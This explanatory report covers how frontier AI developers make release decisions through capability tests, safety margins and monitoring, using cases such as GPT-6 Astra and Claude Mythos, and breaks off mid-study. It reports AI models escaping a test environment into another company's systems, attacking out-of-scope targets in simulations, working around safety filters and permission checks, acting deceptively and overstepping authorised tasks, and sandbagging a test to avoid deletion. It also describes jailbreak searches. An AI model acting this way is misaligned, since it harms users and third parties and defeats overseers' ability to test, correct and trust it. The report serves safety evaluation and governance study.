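# Testing before release, monitoring in use, and safety buffers: how frontier AI developers decide when to release a model

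## How a model reaches its users, and three ways to guard the decision

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and most sell access over the internet. Some of the abilities customers pay for can also be used to cause harm. A model that finds security flaws for a programmer who wants to fix them can also find them for a thief. So each time a company finishes a model, it has to decide who may use it, how soon, and with what protections.

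Developers guard the release decision in three ways. They can test the model and hold it back if it fails. They can act early, leaving a margin of ability or time before the point where they expect danger. Or they can monitor the model in use, and restrict or withdraw it when something goes wrong. How much protection each method gives depends a good deal on when in the model's life the developer applies it, because not every step is easy to reverse.

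### From the training run to the download

The first large step is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text, images and other data to give it broad knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can decline to start pretraining. Declining at this point costs the least money, but it is also the least informed decision, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

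The next stage is post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards what scored well. The developer saves copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and can test them while training continues. A system card is the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several checkpoints. The company bases its final judgement on the version it means to release and the trend leading up to it.

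A developer can also stop in the middle of training, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until the right protections were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company was responding both to Astra and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for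 frontier AI training* was arguing that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, which would make this a routine stopping point.

A company's own staff usually work with a model before the public sees it, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The account adds that a model in internal use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely learn much about this stage.

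The developer then releases the model outside the company, either to selected organisations (a restricted release) or to anyone with an account (a general release). Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes a restricted release in April 2026, when Anthropic shared the first Claude Mythos with partners including Apple and NVIDIA so that they could harden their software against AI attacks. A general version followed in June. A generally released model usually runs as a hosted service, in which customers send requests to computers that the developer controls and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) stay on those computers. A developer can also use both kinds of release at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Everyone can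 use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

Some developers go further and publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody can refuse a user access to the model. People can run it on their own machines and remove any protections it came with, and the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

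A developer can reverse every step short of publication, but only in part. A hosted model can be withdrawn quickly. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to a notice in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Taking a model off sale ends its misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use. But *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argues that training is much harder to undo, because a thief can steal stored weights even when nobody is using the model. Other developers can also train a smaller "student" model on a hosted model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and the student stays in circulation after the original is withdrawn.

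### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here mainly whether it could help someone cause severe harm. To turn the result into a decision, the developer needs a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. To paraphrase OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model meets this threshold if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

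Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, better tools or further training. If testers put too little effort into it, they will underestimate the model's ability, and the results will look more reassuring than they should. Refusals can also lower scores. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on virology, so Anthropic runs some of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual refusals.

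Safeguards limit harm from a capable model. They include filters on requests and answers, rules about who gets access, isolation from the internet, and protection of the weights against theft. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger a response and what that response is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve included safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed the developer to proper elicitation.

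The frameworks also set out who can refuse a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In practice, the process is less mechanical than these rules suggest. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but ultimately makes its threshold decisions on "vibes". He adds that most of these decisions turn out well, but he would like to know what number would have changed them.

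### One model under three guards

Heron is an invented model whose developer has only one worry, that it could break into company networks unaided. The testers build 20 well-defended simulated networks. The developer's framework sets a threshold of ten, and a model that takes over that many or more may not go on sale without stronger safeguards. Heron takes over six.

A rule of this kind is a pre-deployment gate, which bars release until the model has passed set tests or the developer has put set safeguards in place. Heron passes and goes on sale, which is the right result if six is the true number. But suppose the testers gave Heron poor tools, and with good ones it would have taken over 14. Heron would still pass, because the gate depends only on the measured number, and six is below the limit of ten.

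The developer could also use a safety buffer. One kind is a capability margin: the developer still thinks ten is the dangerous level but acts at five, to allow for weak testing and for the better tools that customers will build after release. Heron's measured score of six is above five, so the developer adds the stronger safeguards before release. The other kind is a waiting period, say 60 days between the last test and general release. A few security firms use Heron during that time, and one of them discovers what it can do with proper tools. The drawback of buffers is that a Heron whose true score was six would have faced the same restrictions and delay. The margin also would not have helped if the testers had done even worse and recorded a three.

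In continuous monitoring, the third method, automated systems and human reviewers check a model's activity while it is running and can intervene. Suppose Heron is on sale and a filter flags an account that is using it to probe a hospital's network. A reviewer confirms the problem and closes the account. The developer then tightens the filter or, if the problem is widespread, withdraws Heron. Monitoring can still work when the original test was wrong, as long as somebody notices before the hospital loses its records and Heron is still running on computers the developer controls.

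| Method | Guards against | Assumes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment gate | Dangerous abilities that show up in tests | The testers drew out the model's full ability, and the threshold is in the right place | Before release, or before internal use if the developer tests that early |
| Safety buffer (capability margin or waiting period) | Tests that read too low, abilities that grow after the test, problems that take time to surface | The error is smaller than the margin; somebody uses the waiting time to look | Between the first warning and the expected danger |
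| Continuous monitoring | Misuse and misbehaviour that the tests did not predict | Somebody notices in time, the first harm is bearable, and the developer can still cut off access | While the model is running, inside the company or outside it |

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can err by releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous or by withholding one that would have been safe. Releasing a dangerous model mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, and how much harm it does depends on how quickly the developer can withdraw the model.

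The second mistake costs the developer sales and also deprives security teams, who need the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can help people fix software before attackers have equally good tools. A withheld model can't help with that work. OpenAI has an interest here because it sells such models, but the law blog Inside Privacy draws a similar point from the international report, that it is hard to restrict harmful hacking uses without slowing defensive work. A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters on Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests.

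OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model that looks harmless today, and Anthropic held back the first Mythos because of what it could do to other people's software. The commentator Mowshowitz compares the two cases in *Claude Mythos*. He considers the worry about GPT-2 reasonable at the time, and thinks that a general release of Mythos would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The evidence about GPT-2 is stronger, because OpenAI eventually released it and everyone could see that little happened. Nobody saw what would have happened if Anthropic had given the first Mythos to the public on day one, and a developer that wrongly withholds a model may never learn that it made a mistake.

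Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the developer should release only when the probability of danger is under 1 per cent. If monitoring would catch trouble early enough to prevent nine tenths of that harm, the limit rises to about 9 per cent. Testing estimates *p*, a safety margin allows for error in that estimate, and monitoring reduces *H* without changing *p*.

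Nobody has trustworthy figures for *H* or *B* for a real model. The company collects much of *B* but bears only part of *H*, which is one reason to doubt that it will weigh them fairly. The sum also omits the harm a withheld model could do if it were stolen. A company can also choose to release a model with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies did this in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. In effect, these companies released their models on the assumption that they might already have passed the threshold.

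### Which method carries the weight

Most developers combine the methods. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before release, limited direct access to vetted users, put wider filters on the public version, and monitored its own staff's use of the model. That monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, when the model's behaviour is still unproven, and after public release relies more on the model's training to behave as intended, on filters, and on investigating accounts after the fact.

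The dispute is over how much to rely on each safeguard, which depends on how accurately tests measure a model, how much warning there is before a dangerous ability appears, and how quickly a developer can notice harm and stop it. Someone who trusts the tests will want release to depend strictly on passing them. Someone who doubts the tests, but expects harm to start small on a service the developer controls, can rely more on monitoring. METR calls testing before release probably necessary but insufficient, and wants more effort to go into earlier tests, forecasts of the next model's abilities, security for the weights, and monitoring inside the company. A developer that plans to publish its weights will have no service to monitor and no access to cut off, so it must rely almost entirely on the tests and the safety margin.

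## How testing before release decides whether a model goes out

Much of the work in deciding whether to release a model comes before any testing, because the developer first has to choose which harms to test for and what result would be bad enough to stop the release.

### From a named threat to a published decision

The developer begins by naming a threat and tracing how it could lead to severe harm, usually with help from outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the developers in that industry group, calls this threat modelling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives three scenarios for hacking: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. (GPT-6 Astra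 is the release name of Astra, the model OpenAI slowed down in August.)

Next, the developer sets a capability threshold for each threat. It could instead limit training computation, which is easy to measure, or the risk itself, as aviation regulators do with the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Capability thresholds are more common than either, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from less computation than people expected, and nobody has the accident records needed to estimate risk reliably. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computation is, and easier to measure than risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate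 science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Testers can't measure that ability directly, because doing so would mean running a weapons programme, so they use proxy tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to do this. The simplest is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment looks for one skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, people work through a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

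OpenAI's biology tests on Astra are bottleneck assessments. They focus on hands-on laboratory skill, which the company thinks is the main thing novices lack, and consist of four sets of questions about experiments and how they go wrong. OpenAI based the limit for each set on human experts' scores, using roughly the 80th percentile for three sets and the experts' consensus score for the one on tacit knowledge.

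| Test | Limit | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is part of elicitation. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so OpenAI also calculated what Astra would have scored if it had answered every refused question correctly. This changes the verdict for tacit knowledge. OpenAI also tried different prompts and tools, and it ran some of its harder biology tests on a version of Astra trained without the usual refusals. It still treats the results as a lower bound, because a user with more time or better tools might get better results from the model.

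Three of the four scores were over the limit, and OpenAI classed Astra as "High" for biology. It called this a precaution that later laboratory studies might overturn. Astra scored below the limits on four harder tests for the "Critical" level, though OpenAI admits that most of those limits were hard to set. Those limits are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law, calls for a "holistic judgment" of whether a model has reached a threshold, based on test scores, expert opinion and the quality of the tests. If OpenAI concludes that the model has reached one, the company tests the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then releases the model, adds protections, or holds the model back. OpenAI publishes the system card after this decision.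 Astra's came out on 3 September, the day of release, so most outsiders could not check the reasoning earlier.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's leadership made the release decision for Astra on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and both relied on an internal report about the safeguards. OpenAI published a summary of the report without the details that might help an attacker. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains the rules behind the decision, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have a separate duty to oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU law.

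Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say on release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. Staff could report suspected breaches to that officer anonymously. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and its own management still decides whether to release a model. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a company governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

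In all three companies, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the business that will earn money from it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the testing team separate from the team that builds the model, and making clear who is accountable for acting on the results. These measures should make the evidence more objective, but they do less to change the incentives of the executives who read it.

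### Proving a danger and failing to rule it out

Suppose that a novice cannot make a biological weapon without help troubleshooting laboratory work. If a model is bad at troubleshooting, it cannot supply that help, so the developer can rule the danger out. Even with a model that is good at it, the novice may still lack materials, equipment or patience. Failing the proxy task is therefore good evidence that a model is safe, provided the testing was done well, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. As models improve, they fail fewer of these tasks, and developers lose this evidence of safety well before they have enough evidence to call a model dangerous.

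A developer has to decide how to treat a model when tests don't clearly place it above or below a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, barring surprising advances in the widely available methods for improving a finished model. Otherwise, it would act as though the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI follows a similar rule and has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were.

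Anthropic first used the rule this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model could give a novice significant help with a weapon, though it had not established that Opus 4 could do so. ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts to get weapons help out of the model, and security strong enough to stop thieves without government backing from stealing the weights. Anthropic also had to check whether Opus 4 needed the next level up, ASL-4, and concluded that it did not. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

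Developers add safeguards this early partly because it takes a long time to study convincingly whether a model helps novices in a real laboratory. Without the safeguards, a developer would have to either hold the model back until the results came in or release it before knowing them. Adding the safeguards first lets theKdeveloper release the model while the question is still open. Developers also act early because leaving out needed filters could contribute to an epidemic, which is a much worse mistake than inconveniencing some biologists with unneeded ones.

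The rule works only while the developer has tests hard enough for a safe model to fail. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for the High level in biology may be saturated, meaning that models now score so well that the results no longer distinguish between them, and it is considering dropping them. Once every new model passes the tests, the developer "cannot rule out" dangerous capability in any of them, and the release decision depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

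### Tests with the safeguards off and on

To judge a model's safeguards, a developer has to know what the model can do without them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only with the safeguards off, or only with them on, is misleading. Tests with the safeguards off estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the weights, retraining the model, or finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its refusals). Tests with the safeguards on estimate what someone could do through the ordinary service. Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases.

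| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the developer can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Offer it as a service or publish the weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Model often complies | Probably release it, but fix the refusals before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | Model refuses dangerous requests | Offer a restricted service, keep the weights secret and guard them against theft |
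| Dangerous ability found | Model often complies | Hold it back until the safeguards are stronger |

A developer that tested only with the safeguards on could not tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that refuses harmful requests. Both would look safe, but publishing the dangerous model's weights would be reckless. Testing only without safeguards is also insufficient, because a developer that finds a model dangerous that way still doesn't know whether a restricted service would be safe.

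When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, they found that developers rarely published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that seldom refused, but did not report results for the versions it sold. OpenAI's report on its o1 model covered both and came out best. Outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. OpenAI has since given at least some outsiders broader access. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra both in a version trained without refusals and with safeguards in place.

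The gap between the two kinds of result can be very large. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required it to demonstrate a working attack on a software flaw. The same model completed 92 per cent with the looser settings that OpenAI gives vetted security workers under the Daybreak Blue programme. Astra belongs in the third case of Bowen and colleagues' scheme, which covers models that are dangerous but usually refuse harmful requests, and the decision to release it depended on how reliably its refusals and filters would prevent misuse.

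OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks, one part of which used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The search found new ways to get help with writing attacks, which OpenAI then worked to block. Four outside firms also looked, and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These results are good evidence about jailbreaks that people have already thought of, but attackers keep inventing new ones, so Bowen and colleagues regard such tests as a lower bound on the harm a determined user could do.

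### GPT-6 Astra, from August to December

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It announced this the next day, but did not claim at that point to have shown that Astra had reached the threshold.

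Because of this finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the model's encryption and isolation, and began monitoring all of its tool use, with staff able to interrupt it. OpenAI also told the US government. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

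Over the next few weeks, OpenAI looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted this result because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. So OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

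The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a major browser, but the experts noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

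On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. A stricter reader could have disputed this, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, as a developer should when the evidence is this close.

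In the same announcement, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, based on tests of its behaviour under pressure. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest to the filters. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what had happened at Hugging Face, by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks with a shortcut available through the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that selected customers got the model first. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so nobody outside the company can say how much the finding delayed the launch.

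The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release and published its results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The institute asked Astra to complete a hacking exercise in a wholly simulated world, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with its score of zero on OpenAI's own test, but the two tests used different situations. OpenAI had designed its test around one known incident, so a good result there may not carry over to other situations. OpenAI had already amended its system card on 9 September to add that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere.

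The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, gave more evidence on Astra's hacking ability. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and security specialists reviewed its design. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke into it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

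These results support the Critical classification and bear on its second part, the attack from start to finish, which the browser tests had covered less well. They do not show that a customer could do the same, because the institute had switched off the safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results came out almost three months after Astra went on sale. The published evidence for OpenAI's September classification comes from OpenAI's own tests and Irregular's, not from Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to reassess their defences, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

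### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that stayed in

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

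OpenAI had found Astra extremely dangerous in the wrong hands but released it anyway, because it trusted the safeguards and the model's own restraint. It did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it could not rely on that model's restraint. Filters that look for criminal requests do little when a user asks for something innocent and the model oversteps while doing it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said that an agent stays in scope when it does only what the user has authorised, and that it must also tell the user accurately what it did. Both matter more once an agent has access to people's files and accounts. He compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also pointed out that nobody could tell from the information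 OpenAI had released how likely this model was to cause harm.

That makes the decision hard to assess from outside. OpenAI did give up a planned launch, which is some evidence that its release process can stop a product the company wanted to sell. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. He also warned that a developer can train a model until it does well on the test it failed without fixing the cause of the behaviour, so he wants evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

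### When nobody can take the release back

The case for making release depend on test results is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone, as with published weights. Users can remove the model's refusals, so the only relevant test results are those obtained with the safeguards off. Bowen and colleagues therefore call open release clearly unsafe for any model with dangerous abilities, even one that reliably refuses harmful requests.

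Monitoring cannot reduce the harm from published weights, so the developer should accept a much smaller chance of danger than it would for a hosted service and require much more convincing evidence of safety from its tests. Some harms are permanent even with a hosted service, because closing a user's account does not stop a pathogen or a self-spreading computer attack that the user has already released. A developer that wrongly holds a model back, however, can still release it after a delay.

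The main objection to holding back a model is that other developers will soon publish something similar. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on hacking tasks. Its later comparison found a smaller gap, about four months according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On those figures, one company holding back a model gives defenders a few months to prepare. The institute thinks that time is valuable, but cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in ability that closed models made in April 2026.

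If they do, the developers who publish model weights will make the most important decisions. A model with Astra's abilities could not pass a sensible test for open release, because everything that persuaded OpenAI to release Astra was either a refusal that users could train away or a filter running on OpenAI's own computers.

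## Why a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous

A model that passes a test is less likely to be dangerous. How much less likely depends on how common dangerous models are among the models the developer tests, and on how many of the dangerous ones the test misses.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80 of the dangerous models and clears 810 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a model that has passed still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the chance rises to 5.8 per cent.

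| Invented case | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of models dangerous, test catches 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 10% of models dangerous, test catches 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 30% of models dangerous, test catches 50% | 150 | 630 | 19.2% |

In the earlier example, the developer should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is under 1 per cent, or under about 9 per cent with effective monitoring. If 10 per cent of models are dangerous, passing either version of the test would justify offering the model as a closely monitored service but not publishing its weights. If 30 per cent are dangerous, passing the weaker version justifies neither. Dangerous abilities become more common as models improve, so passing the same test with the same error rate gives less and less reassurance.

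Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test catches, because developers seldom find out which of the models they passed were dangerous. Several errors can lower that share, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Weak elicitation

A test records the best performance the testers managed to get from the model, but an attacker may get a better one, partly through skill with prompts and tools and partly by making more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 2 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about a 98 per cent chance in 200, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. Anthropic scores its long virology tasks on five attempts, but a determined attacker could keep trying for weeks.

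This error is hard to measure because testers would need to know the model's true ability. They can only compare a weaker attempt with a stronger one. When OpenAI adjusted for Astra's refusals, the verdict on tacit knowledge changed, but the adjustment corrected for only one cause of the error. Developers can set a capability margin to allow for such errors, but they have to guess how wide to make it.

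A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that by the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes sandbag when a prompt told them to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. But the setting gave it a reason to fail, so the case does not show that models sandbag in ordinary tests.

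Training gives some protection against sandbagging. In February 2026, in its first periodic report on the risk from all its models, Anthropic argued that reinforcement learning on coding tasks discourages sandbagging because it rewards the model for doing well on anything the company can check. The argument is weaker for work that is hard to check. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging in its own research just by looking for areas where the model did unusually badly.

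### Tasks that stand in for the real threat

Testers can elicit everything a model is able to do and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's test of Astra's restraint, for example, did not predict how the model would behave in the AI Security Institute's simulation. The problem is worse in biology, because nobody can run the real task and the substitute tests give conflicting results.

When Anthropic (2026) explained the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that it had expected its capability thresholds to be much clearer.

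According to Anthropic's risk report, Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, scored 48.3 per cent on a multiple-choice virology test with images, compared with 22.1 per cent for human experts. It also beat the human baseline on all four parts of a set of laboratory questions.

Anthropic also ran a more realistic test, in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People working without Claude averaged 25 per cent and people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. That is 2.53 times as much, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. But the company reported the 63 per cent with an error of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even before allowing for uncertainty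 about the control group. However, every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic did not repeat this trial with Opus 4.6. It reserves the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could still decide which safeguards apply, and gives stronger models the stricter protections without a trial. It lists three reasons why even good test scores are weak evidence of how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work: attackers' skills are unknown, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and the test tasks are only proxies for the dangerous ones.

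### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The obvious way to settle the matter is to test what novices can do in a laboratory. Anthropic said that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", but that the results were still ambiguous and that stronger models come out before studies of this length are finished. It did not name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) probably describes it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, helped to fund that study, and several Anthropic staff helped with the design, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

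The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters on dangerous topics switched off. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using AI models, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They had the equipment and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

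The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

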